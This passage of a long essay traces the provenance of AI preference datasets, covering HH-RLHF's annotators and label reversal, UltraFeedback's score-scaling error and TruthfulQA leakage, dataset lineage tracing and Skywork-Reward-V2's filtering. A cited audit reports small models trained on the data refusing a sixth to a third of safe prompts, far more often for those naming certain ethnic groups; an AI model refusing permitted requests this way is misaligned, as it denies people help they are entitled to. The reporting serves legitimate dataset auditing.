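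### The people who chose

Most of the annotators came from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. Roughly 20 MTurk workers produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4%, or more than 6,000 comparisons, each. One prolific annotator's quirks could therefore noticeably affect the dataset.

The team chose which workers to keep by reading samples of their conversations. It conjectured that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge replies well. It banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone for disagreeing with others. The regular group eventually had around 30 members, about half of them from Upwork. The MTurk members still produced 80–85% of that group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they were paid per task, which encouraged them to work fast. A second,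 looser group mostly did red teaming.

Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspected that the sample was harder than the dataset as a whole. The annotators checked few facts and often preferred replies with broken links.

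This happened even though the team had instructed annotators that lying isn't helpful and warned them about invented websites. Otherwise the team mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It discussed difficult cases with the regular group every day on Slack, and at some intermediate stage sent them a list of more advanced things to try. One suggestion was to ask for a very concise or very long answer and reward the model for complying.

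Two other practices affected what a label means. Annotators could show how strongly they preferred a reply, and the team left out every comparison with the weakest preference. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told annotators to use the middle buttons when two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. This partly let annotators discard bad comparisons, which seems sensible. But the team published only the rule, so outsiders cannot tell how many comparisons it removed or which subjects lost the most.

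During the online round, Upwork annotators could also edit a reply. The team assumed that each edit was an improvement and stored the edited version as preferred over the original. In these pairs, which make up less than 10% of the online data, an annotator wrote part of the preferred reply, and nobody compared the two versions before the team labelled them.

### What reached the files

An auditor who wants to use all this has to look in several places:

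| Where it survives | What survives |
|---|---|
| With each pair | The conversation so far, the two replies and a label for the preferred one |
| In the division into files | Whether the pair is about helpfulness or harmlessness and, for helpfulness, which round it came from |
| Only in the paper | Recruitment and pay, the changing workforce, the 63% agreement, the instructions and Slack advice, the rule for weak preferences, the existence of edited replies, demographic totals |
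| Nowhere public | Who gave each label and when, which instructions applied, which model or person wrote each reply in the later rounds, how strong the preference was, and the discarded comparisons |

Anthropic must have held some of the information in the last row, since the team could calculate each platform's share of a week's labels. The demographic survey's 143 answers, however, were collected anonymously, so even Anthropic could not have linked them to labels. This protected the annotators, but it means the survey describes the workforce and cannot show whose preferences dominate the data.

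The separate files preserve a coarse version of the original order. Each is rather like an archival series because it contains the products of one task and one kind of model. *Olmo-HH-Helpful*, posted by the user xiaoqingsun004 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, describes training a model on the base helpfulness pairs alone. This would have been hard if Anthropic had published a single shuffled file.

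But the rounds are larger than batches. The online file contains 22,000 comparisons collected over about five weeks, or about 4,400 a week. Anthropic kept replacing the models during that time and often ran several at once, and an auditor cannot tell the first week's comparisons from the last week's.

An auditor should be able to recover part of the finer order from the text. Each pair includes the conversation up to that point, so pairs from the same chat share an opening and could be matched and put back in sequence. This would also show which labels came from the same sitting, and so almost certainly from the same annotator, but it would not link different conversations by the same annotator.

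The release also differs slightly from the paper. Chehbouni and colleagues counted 160,800 training pairs, of which 118,263 were about helpfulness, which fits the total of 118,000 for the three helpfulness rounds. The other 42,537 pairs were about harmlessness. That is roughly the size of the base round alone, so the 2,000 red-teaming comparisons from the second round seem to be missing. They are too few to matter much for training, but a process record would show whether they were left out, so readers would not have to infer it from the counts.

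In the harmlessness data, red-teaming annotators picked the more harmful reply, but the released files mark the less harmful one as preferred, so Anthropic reversed the labels at some point before release. The reversal is logically sound because, with only two replies, picking the worse one also identifies the better one. But the annotators never endorsed the replies marked as preferred, and someone who reads only the files would assume they had.

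Bai and colleagues report that in early versions of the experiment, annotators had to provoke harmful replies and then pick the least harmful one, which confused some of them and often led to errors. The paper does not say whether any of those early labels are in the dataset. If any are, annotators produced them under a different procedure from the rest, and nothing in the files identifies them.

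### What a merged file destroys

Suppose the rounds had disagreed about length. The numbers here are invented, apart from the sizes of the rounds. In the base round, annotators prefer the longer reply in 60% of 44,000 comparisons. In the online round, they prefer it in 40% of 22,000. Someone who merges the two files and counts will find

$$\frac{0.60 \times 44{,}000 + 0.40 \times 22{,}000}{66{,}000} = \frac{35{,}200}{66{,}000} \approx 0.53$$

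The analyst would report a slight preference for long replies that appeared in neither round. The pooled share also depends on how many labels Anthropic collected in each round. If a later user discarded half the base round to save computing time, the share would fall to exactly 50%, even though no annotator had changed a choice.

Keeping the files apart solves this problem, because anyone can then calculate the 60% and 40% rates, but it does not explain the difference between them. The change in models may explain it. Perhaps the base model's long replies contained more information, while the later models padded theirs, and every annotator's rate fell from 60% to 40% in response.

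Another explanation is that the annotators changed. Some people might pick the longer reply 70% of the time and others 30% of the time, whatever the model. If the first group gave three-quarters of the labels in the base round, the longer reply would be chosen 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time. If they gave only a quarter of the labels in the online round, it would be chosen 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% of the time. The counts would be identical to those in the first explanation, although nobody's taste had changed.

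With annotator identifiers, an auditor could look at people who worked in both rounds. Under the first explanation they would all drop, while under the second each would stay near 70% or 30%. A drop could still come from the new models or new instructions. A lab could answer the question more directly by giving later annotators some of the old pairs to label again, but it would have to plan this while the collection was still running and record which pairs were repeats.

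HH-RLHF has a severe form of this problem. The models and the workforce both changed between the base round and the end of the online round. Anthropic also raised pay for tasks with the slower rejection-sampling models, added the editing option and, at some point, sent the Slack message that encouraged requests for very short and very long answers. That message alone could have shifted measured length preference in either direction.

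The cause affects how much weight a developer should give the later labels. If the newer models' long replies are padded, the later labels are a better guide to how people would judge the current model. If the workforce changed, giving those labels more weight only favors the preferences of the later workers.

### Copies and catalogues

People who copy the dataset often lose the rounds. Google Dataset Search lists a Chinese version that somebody made with a translation tool. Its merged training file most likely contains the base round twice, once in each language, and nothing from the later rounds. The listing names separate Chinese files only for the base round, with 42,394 harmlessness pairs and 43,722 helpfulness pairs. Together these make 86,116, and twice that is 172,232, close to the merged file's total of about 170,000 Chinese and English pairs. The original has 160,800 pairs, so the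 similar total could hide the missing rounds. The Chinese harmlessness file is also 143 pairs shorter than the English one, apparently because of a cleaning step whose rules the listing does not give.

Even the name of a dataset's creator can be missing from its catalogue records. TIB, the German national library of science and technology, runs a catalogue that gives datasets permanent identifiers. At least four of its records, all from December 2024, describe HH-RLHF or part of it, and none names Bai or Anthropic as the author. *Anthropic HH dataset* (2024) credits Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, and *Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness* (2024) credits Jinnai and Honda. *HH-RLHF* (2024) credits Xu and eight others, and lists a reward model from a different project, OpenAssistant, as the data's homepage. *Anthropic Helpfulness Base* (2024) treats one part of the data as a separate dataset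 and credits Dwaracherla and three others.

Each record points to a later paper, so the catalogue probably lists researchers who had used the data as its creators. Someone who already knows where HH-RLHF came from can easily spot the mistake, but a catalogue is supposed to help people who don't know.

### An audit of the text

Chehbouni and colleagues, who had no connection with the collection, believed theirs was the first external audit of a preference dataset. They took a random tenth of the preferred replies in the harmlessness data, about 4,200, and sorted them by hand into three categories:

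- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for a good reason, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The reply was harmless only because the model had failed. It might repeat the question, say that it did not understand or produce nonsense.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model went along with the request or insulted some group, and the other reply was worse. In one preferred reply, the model recommended places to buy a slave online.

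With 4,200 cases, the sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. The labelling is a bigger source of doubt, because it relied on the auditors' own judgement, mostly with one person per conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the two labels matched in roughly seven out of ten. This is moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 after correcting for matches expected by chance. The totals for each category hardly changed, though, so the overall results seem sound even if many individual labels are open to dispute.

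The auditors call this an "illusion of choice", because many annotators had to choose between a harmful reply and a slightly less harmful one. They also write that annotators preferred a failing reply to a toxic one. The history of the labels changes that interpretation, because the annotators were looking for the most harmful reply. Once they had picked it, the nonsensical reply became the "preferred" one by default. So the high share of failures probably reflects the task much more than the annotators' judgement.

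Bai and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They wrote that models could learn what not to do from the red-teaming data, but that it contained hardly any examples of a good response to a harmful request. They wanted models to behave more like a "hostage negotiator", who engages with people and tries to talk them out of doing harm, and they advised others to have annotators pick the better reply. The audit added a measurement of how rare good responses were, using only the published text.

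Word counts also showed that the helpfulness prompts were often about food, while the harmlessness prompts tended towards slurs and crime. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness data. Some red-teaming prompts were not hostile, such as a question about whether time flows only forward.

### What small models learned

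Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on the data using DPO to find out whether any of this affects a trained model. They picked these small, older models because none had received much safety training, so any caution the models showed would probably come from HH-RLHF. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness data alone, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded the roughly 4% of pairs whose prompts mentioned any of 50 identity terms.

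They tested the models with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, so a good model should answer them and refuse the others. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
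| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Models trained on the harmlessness data clearly learned to refuse, and they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts. But the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in replies where a model says it doesn't understand. When asked how to terminate a contract, the version of Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised and asked for the question again. Nearly half the preferred replies in the harmlessness data were failures of this kind, so some of the measured refusals may be imitations of those replies rather than signs of caution.

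The auditors then inserted different identity terms into the same prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young". Filtering the training data lowered the refusal rate for almost all the terms, which supports the idea that the models had learned to associate certain groups with harm. The evidence from the general test is weaker because, after filtering, Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts and all three models refused fewer unsafe ones. Filtering may simply have made the models less cautious in general.

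Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to test training methods or cited the paper as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a drawback of safety training, and the auditors found that authors usually treated it as unavoidable. Bai and colleagues also expected some real tension, but they attributed part of it to their decision to have annotators pick the more harmful reply. That explanation was in their paper but not in the dataset files, and later papers largely omitted it.

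### Questions the text could not answer

The audit's counts and training experiments used only the released pairs. The auditors knew about the red-teaming instructions from the paper. Several obvious follow-up questions would have required records that nobody outside Anthropic has:

- Did many annotators write the prompts about Muslims and Jews, or only a few? If a handful of people wrote most of them, a developer could limit how many pairs each person contributes. If nearly everyone did, the instructions would be the more likely cause.
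- How strong was the preference when both replies were harmful? If most of these preferences were weak, a slightly stricter rule for dropping comparisons might have removed them.
- Did the share of failed replies change as the team gave more guidance? The base round is one undated block, so its early labels cannot be compared with its late ones.

The first question is probably the most important because so few people did most of the work. The 80% figure covers all the data, and the looser group did much of the red teaming, so the concentration in the red-teaming data could be higher or lower.

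### How much content analysis can recover

A dataset without provenance records can still be interpreted. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to turn preference pairs into a short list of written principles that explain the choices, which people can then check for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, went further and analysed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, without deciding in advance what to look for.

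The method has three steps. First, the researchers convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one reply's list from the other's, and train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The network learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four apply to each pair. Second, a language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers discard descriptions that fail a check on other pairs. Third, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant.

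In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a reply's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, as did going along with a violent or illegal request. Evasion and compliance can both lower a reply's chances because the data comes from two tasks. Annotators who want help tend to mark down evasive replies, and red-teamers pick out the compliant ones as harmful.

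The method works quite well, with the features achieving an average of 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing across the datasets. Movva and colleagues also found that some datasets conflict, which matters to anyone who merges them. Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else, with a drop of 31 points, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred replies that deflected unethical requests. A model trained on both would learn from contradictory preferences, and a developer can discover this without knowing the annotators' names.

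Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, and they had to look beyond the labels to explain some of them. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to discuss values, but PRISM's replies differed mostly in tone and in whether the model would engage at all, while Community Alignment's differed more in the substance of the advice. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the makers produced the replies. PRISM drew them from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values. The difference was visible in the text of the replies, but explaining it required the datasets' documentation, which supplied the likely cause.

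Researchers used the Community Alignment dataset to estimate how much each annotator cared about particular features. With only a few examples from each person, these estimates improved predictions of that person's other choices. Nobody can do the same with HH-RLHF as released, because the labels of its 20 or so most prolific annotators are mixed together without identifiers.

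## UltraFeedback and its corrected copies

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so it is not strictly a human preference dataset, though developers train on it in the same way. Its history is unusually easy to follow. In late 2023, one group released it, a second copied it and a third corrected the copy, all in public, and they left enough messages for an outsider to reconstruct most of the chain of custody.

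### What GPT-4 judged

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* because they wanted more feedback than they thought human annotators could supply at a reasonable cost. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one, picking the four at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. That should have produced 255,868 answers, but they report 255,864, so one prompt apparently has none.

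GPT-4 then assessed the answers in two passes. In the first, it received all four answers to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written rationales. In the second, it received one answer at a time, wrote a critique as a tutor might, and gave an overall score of up to 10.

UltraFeedback is better documented than most human datasets, since an outsider can find out which model rated the answers, what instructions it had and what reasons it gave. It is less clear that the ratings were unbiased. GPT-4 was the annotator but also one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own answers. The GPT models scored highest on all four qualities, though they may have been the best models.

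Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed GPT-4 could substitute for human annotators. A reward model they trained only on GPT-4's ratings predicted an average of 66.8% of people's choices across four human-labelled datasets, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding human data to the training raised the average to 71.0%.

### From four answers to one pair

Developers had good reason to copy the dataset. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on 14 preference datasets and got the best results from UltraFeedback. The model averaged 61.0 across their tests with UltraFeedback and 58.1 with HH-RLHF, which supplied more than twice as many pairs.

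H4, a research team at Hugging Face, made an early and influential copy of UltraFeedback to train its model Zephyr-7B. The team used DPO, which needs pairs of answers, so it kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as "chosen" and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected" (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). It didn't always reject the worst answer because random selection made the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart.

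Four answers to a prompt can be compared in six pairs, and Cui and colleagues got 340,025 usable pairs from their ratings. The Zephyr copy kept one pair per prompt, less than a fifth of that total.

According to Argilla, a data annotation company that examined the file, H4 used the overall score from GPT-4's critiques. Tunstall and colleagues, however, wrote that they selected the answer with the "highest mean score", which sounds like the average of the four ratings. The error that Argilla went on to find affected only the overall scores, so anyone who relied on the paper would have thought H4's copy was unaffected.

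### Tens for the worst answers

In November 2023 Argilla's staff loaded the data into their own software, sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen answer and read the ones at the top. Some of the chosen answers were plainly bad. The staff then added GPT-4's critiques to the display and found very negative ones beside scores of 10.

On 27 November an Argilla developer wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that answers with the lowest score, "1 or less", had ended up with 10, 8.0 or 7.5 (dvsrepo, 2023, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*). Those numbers are 1, 0.8 and 0.75 multiplied by ten. A likely explanation is that a script mistook any score up to 1 for a fraction and rescaled it.

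The critiques made the diagnosis possible. From the score alone, a bad answer marked 10 could have been an odd judgement by GPT-4. But GPT-4 had produced the critique and the score in the same pass, so a scathing critique beside a score of 10 pointed to a processing fault. Archivists similarly keep a file's papers together because one document can reveal an error in another.

Argilla first identified hundreds of cases and later put the number at about 2,000 "examples", without specifying whether these were answers or prompts. If they were answers, the error affected only 0.8% of the original dataset. It would have affected a larger share of the Zephyr copy, though, because the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and an answer with a false 10 would nearly always have the highest score. If each of the 2,000 belonged to a different prompt, about 3% of the pairs could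 have trained Zephyr to prefer an answer that GPT-4 had rated among the worst.

The error may also have misled the dataset's makers. Cui and colleagues found that a reward model trained with the overall scores did worse than one trained with the averaged ratings. The gap was clearest on a set of human judgements called WebGPT, where the first model got 62.0% right and the second 65.2%. They suggested that separate ratings are more precise, and that seeing all four answers together kept GPT-4's standards consistent. Both explanations are sensible, but if the experiment used the scores as first released, some of the gap may have come from bad answers with top marks.

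### Test questions in the training data

The other known problem is that UltraFeedback's prompts include all the instructions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions. Cui and colleagues disclosed this in their paper.

The UltraFeedback team searched its data for test questions by looking for runs of 13 words shared with AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and two other collections. They removed 48 items as a result. They said they had not checked thoroughly against other benchmarks and advised users to do so before training. H4 then trained Zephyr on the data and reported a TruthfulQA score of 57.44, the highest among the models of its size in the comparison.

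Cui and colleagues valued TruthfulQA partly because its reference answers made it easier for GPT-4 to judge honesty. UltraFeedback may therefore have leaked some of the answers through its ratings, as well as the questions themselves.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI noticed that UltraFeedback contained prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and Ivison and colleagues counted 811 of them, almost the whole benchmark. Argilla then warned that the TruthfulQA results for Zephyr and Argilla's own model were probably inaccurate. Nobody knows by how much, because finding out would require retraining Zephyr without those prompts.

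### Who corrected what

Argilla reported the scoring error to UltraFeedback's makers and to H4. As dvilasuero recorded in an edit to the documentation of Argilla's model, H4 responded quickly and ran an extra experiment to check the company's alternative. Meanwhile Argilla published a new copy, and then copies of that copy. Argilla lists them in a public collection, which helps to fill in the chain:

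| Version | Maker | Preferred answer | Scoring error | TruthfulQA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as first released | Cui and colleagues | None marked; all four answers kept with their scores | Present | Present |
| Zephyr copy, as first released | H4 | Highest overall score | Present | Present |
| First Argilla copy | Argilla | Highest average of the four ratings | Avoided | Present |
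| Cleaned copy | Argilla | Highest average | Avoided | Removed |
| Expanded copy | Argilla | Highest average, paired with every rejected answer | Avoided | Removed |

Argilla's first copy ignored the faulty scores rather than repairing them. It used the averaged ratings instead, which changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases. The scoring error affected at most around 3% of the pairs, so nearly all the changes must have come from the new way of choosing.

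It is hard to tell what the correction achieved. Argilla used Zephyr's training recipe with the new data to make a model called Notus, which it says it released on 1 December 2023. Notus beat a reference model in 91.42% of AlpacaEval comparisons and Zephyr did so in 90.60%, but the standard error of Zephyr's figure is about one percentage point, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On MT-Bench, Notus scored slightly lower than Zephyr, with 7.30 against 7.34.

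Argilla said it was an open question whether the ratings or the overall scores would work better once the overall scores were fixed. Ivison and colleagues later tried both on 60,908 pairs each and got average results of 61.0 with the ratings and 60.3 with the overall scores. To interpret that small difference, readers need to know whether the overall scores were the faulty or the repaired ones, and the name "overall" doesn't distinguish them.

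Argilla's posts date the discovery of the errors in the original dataset to within days, but they describe the repair only as work in progress and give no date from which users could trust the file.

Uncorrected copies almost certainly still exist, because anyone who downloaded the data before a fix would have kept the old scores. It is harder to find out who still trains on them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the copy made for Zephyr and gives its size as 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. That is roughly 870 fewer than the original number of prompts. Since 811 of the original prompts came from TruthfulQA, this file had probably lost those. But correcting the scores would not change the number of rows, so the size doesn't show whether they had been corrected.

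### What "chosen" and "rejected" leave out

For each prompt, the original dataset contains 16 ratings, four overall scores and GPT-4's written comments. Someone who keeps only a chosen and a rejected answer discards these. An auditor might still notice that a chosen answer was bad, but could not tell whether the cause was a processing error or poor judgement.

Reducing the ratings to one label also means deciding how much each quality matters. Suppose answer A gets 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty but 2 for helpfulness, while answer B gets 4 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness. A wins on the plain average, 4.25 to 4.0, but B wins if helpfulness counts twice, 4.2 to 3.8. A user needs the separate ratings to see this disagreement or choose other weights, because the label records only which answer won.

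A 2026 study, *Helpful or Safe?*, rescored 500 random pairs with reward models to investigate what the labels represent. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed on only 45.2%, which the study takes as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety.

The labels agreed with the safety scorer on 226 of 500 pairs (45.2%), where coin-flipping would give about 250. A gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the labels may lean slightly against the scorer, but mostly they seem unrelated to it. Reducing the ratings to pairs cannot fully explain this, because GPT-4 never rated safety. The original ratings would show how the four qualities it did rate traded off against one another, but not how safe each response was.

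General-purpose scorers disagree often enough to make audits difficult. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets and found that in four of them, including UltraFeedback, a reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. If a reward model disagrees with a quarter of the labels and the scoring error made 3% of them wrong, at most one disputed pair in eight comes from that error. The rest are differences of taste, close calls or mistakes by the reward model. Argilla could separate these cases using the critiques, which it could not have done from the preference pairs alone.

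### Into larger mixtures

Cui and colleagues, who made UltraFeedback, were also among the first to mix it with other data. They trained their main reward model on 749,702 pairs from four sources, including the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, so the model's scores reflect the preferences of Anthropic's small group of annotators as well as GPT-4's.

The Allen Institute for AI later assembled TuluDPO, a mixture of 272,898 pairs, for its Tülu 3 models. Some of the prompts came from a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions, so at least one derived dataset included that correction. A mixture can also reuse a dataset's prompts without its labels if its developers generate new answers and have them judged again, as the Tülu 3 team did for much of its data. An auditor told only that TuluDPO "uses UltraFeedback" would not know whether it also included GPT-4's 2023 judgements.

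Djuhera and colleagues then built another mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets they had compared. Because the five included both UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, the same prompt could have come from both, with different answers and labels. They filtered out redundant and low-quality pairs, leaving a dataset 30% smaller than TuluDPO that gave better results on key benchmarks. They also published their annotations of all five datasets, so others can check at least some of the reasons for their selection.

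### Tracing descent

Two studies from 2026 show how far outsiders can reconstruct such family trees, one starting from what dataset makers had written and the other from the data itself.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, built a system of language-model agents to read dataset documentation. Starting with 83 popular datasets, the agents collected each dataset's Hugging Face description and any linked papers, code repositories and blog posts. They then listed the sources each dataset's makers had used, recording the kind of reuse, the supporting evidence and a confidence level for each source. The agents repeated the process for every source they found, while people checked the doubtful cases. This produced a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

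The graph showed that developers sometimes include the same material twice without realising it. In the dataset open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the items were redundant because it combined one dataset with a larger one that already contained the first. Test questions also spread between datasets. Li and colleagues found benchmark material in 19 datasets, including material from TruthfulQA. Caco-1.3M contains 37.95% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Its developers never added the benchmark themselves, but they used two datasets to which it had been added.

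An agent that read the UltraFeedback paper could have found the TruthfulQA problem before H4 trained Zephyr, because Cui and colleagues listed the benchmark as a source. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot recover a source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to hide.

*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces individual items across datasets. It covers data for training models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, so its results do not carry over directly to preference data. The researchers converted each problem into a hash, a 40-character code that stays the same as long as the text does. They then went through the datasets in order of release to find where each problem had first appeared.

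Hashes miss a problem that someone has reworded or reformatted. For the items that hashing left unmatched, Huang and colleagues used a language model to find similar texts and checked the proposed matches by hand. If more than 1% of the items still had no source, they looked for datasets they had overlooked and started again. They eventually traced over 99.7% of about 1.45 million items to 20 original sources. They also found 36,148 items that closely matched questions in 14 mathematics benchmarks, and suspected they had missed more because their similarity threshold was strict.

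This approach would find TruthfulQA questions even in a dataset with no documentation. Neither method, however, would have found the scoring error, which changed no prompt and added no source. The faulty and corrected versions of UltraFeedback would produce the same prompt hashes. Preference data would also need a hash of the answers and labels, which would show that two copies differed but not which was right.

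Even simple information gets lost when people copy datasets. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. The error rate presumably covers only the licences that the sites did state, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. A licence is a single line that an uploader can copy from the source, so less standard facts, such as which of two scores decides the chosen answer, probably survive no better.

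### Versions and withdrawal notices

Fairly ordinary record-keeping could have prevented most of the confusion over UltraFeedback's copies. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that a repository assign a new version number whenever a data file changes, document the change and give each dataset a responsible contact. The 2026 paper that used the Zephyr copy could then have settled the question of its scores by citing a version number.

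*Skywork-Reward* (2024) found that some prompts in its dataset of 80,000 preference pairs matched prompts in RewardBench, a test for reward models. The team labeled the contaminated dataset v0.1, removed the matching pairs to make v0.2, and trained a model on each version. Contamination normally inflates test scores, but the model trained on v0.1 did worse. The team suspected that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. Because the team kept both versions instead of replacing the file, others can examine that explanation.

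A checksum changes whenever the file does, so it doesn't depend on people recording changes honestly, as a version number does. If H4 had published a checksum of its training file with Zephyr, an auditor could now check any surviving copy against it.

Some datasets need a warning as well as a new version. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), Ananny, Corry and colleagues identified several datasets that continued to circulate after their makers had deprecated them, meaning declared that people should stop using them. They proposed that a deprecation notice should cover risk, how to limit the harm of withdrawal, how users can appeal, the timeline, what happens to the data afterwards, and checks at publication. They also wanted a central repository to archive datasets and track changes.

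*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) explains that access after deprecation usually continues only for research, legal or historical purposes, and that authors confirm in a publication check that they have not used a deprecated version. For UltraFeedback, this check would probably have helped most, since much of the dataset's later use has been in research papers.

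An auditor also needs continued access to the faulty scores, because Zephyr was trained on them and its behaviour cannot be explained by studying the repaired ones. If a dataset's makers overwrite a bad file, they help people who train new models but destroy evidence about existing ones. The archival solution is to keep both versions, with a clear notice on the old one and restrictions on its use if necessary.

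Argilla could report the error but had no authority to withdraw either H4's copy or the original. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes allowing government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations to issue lists of deprecated benchmarks, partly because some benchmarks no longer have a developer who could deprecate them. The same arrangement could be used for preference datasets, but it would need safeguards because a company that sells data or annotation tools has an interest in declaring other people's datasets defective.

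Each measure would have repaired a different part of the chain:

| Measure | What it would have repaired |
|---|---|
| Tracing sources and matching text | The passage of TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback into Zephyr |
| Checksum published with the model | Doubt about which file trained Zephyr |
| Version number with a list of changes | Doubt about whether later users had the faulty scores, and about when the repair took place |
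| Withdrawal notice and publication check | Continued use of the faulty version after November 2023 |

Version numbers and checksums would not have caught the scoring error. It was already in the dataset when Cui and colleagues released it, so the first version number and checksum would have belonged to a faulty file. People found the error by reading answers and comparing two records of the same judgement. A program could have done much of that work by flagging every answer with an overall score of 10 and an average rating below 2, but only in a version that still contained both numbers.

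## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the choice of which pairs to keep

Argilla's staff found UltraFeedback's scoring error by sorting some 60,000 pairs and reading the ones at the top. Developers now pool tens of millions of public preference pairs and have to use models to make most of the decisions about what to keep. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest selection of this kind. They worked at Skywork AI, which had published the earlier Skywork-Reward dataset. They pooled about 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million and rejected 14 million. A conference version of the paper, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, also gives the first two figures.

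The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, mostly on Hugging Face. A model had written the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. The project collected few new preferences and mainly decided which existing labels to trust.

### The filters in order

The team took only datasets whose licences allowed reuse. It then removed pairs with an empty answer, exact duplicates, and pairs whose prompt shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the pairs that the overlap test flagged were false alarms.

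The selection itself began with the 80,000 pairs of the team's earlier dataset, in the version with RewardBench prompts removed. Skywork had reported how many pairs it removed to make that version (4,957) and which source they came from. Skywork-Reward-V2 does not report how many pairs any single filter removed.

In the first stage, language models wrote a short profile of each pair, covering the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a user would want, and how to judge the answers. Human annotators could see the profile when they checked a pair. They could also use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair for which an annotator could not tell which answer was better.

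The team then trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For every test pair, a program retrieved similar pairs from the pool, with more for those where the reward model was weak. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability $p$ above 0.5, the program retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so it retrieved four at 0.6 and one at 0.9. If the reward model got the test pair wrong, the program retrieved eight. Several language models voted on the retrieved pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. The team repeated this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

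The second stage covered the remaining 39 million or so pairs without human involvement. It relied mainly on two reward models, the best one from the first stage and a "gold" model trained only on human-checked labels. It kept a pair if the original label agreed with the gold model and also with either the other reward model or the language-model judges. A reward model only had to score the chosen answer higher to count as agreeing, so a predicted probability of 51% counted the same as 99%.

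The team also swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the discarded pairs and used them to train an experimental reward model. Skywork describes that model's training data as the complete 40 million pairs with about a third reversed, and recommends the model only for research. The paper, however, describes the reversed pairs as those that "agree with humans", which could mean only some of the 14 million discarded pairs.

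### Six decisions about value

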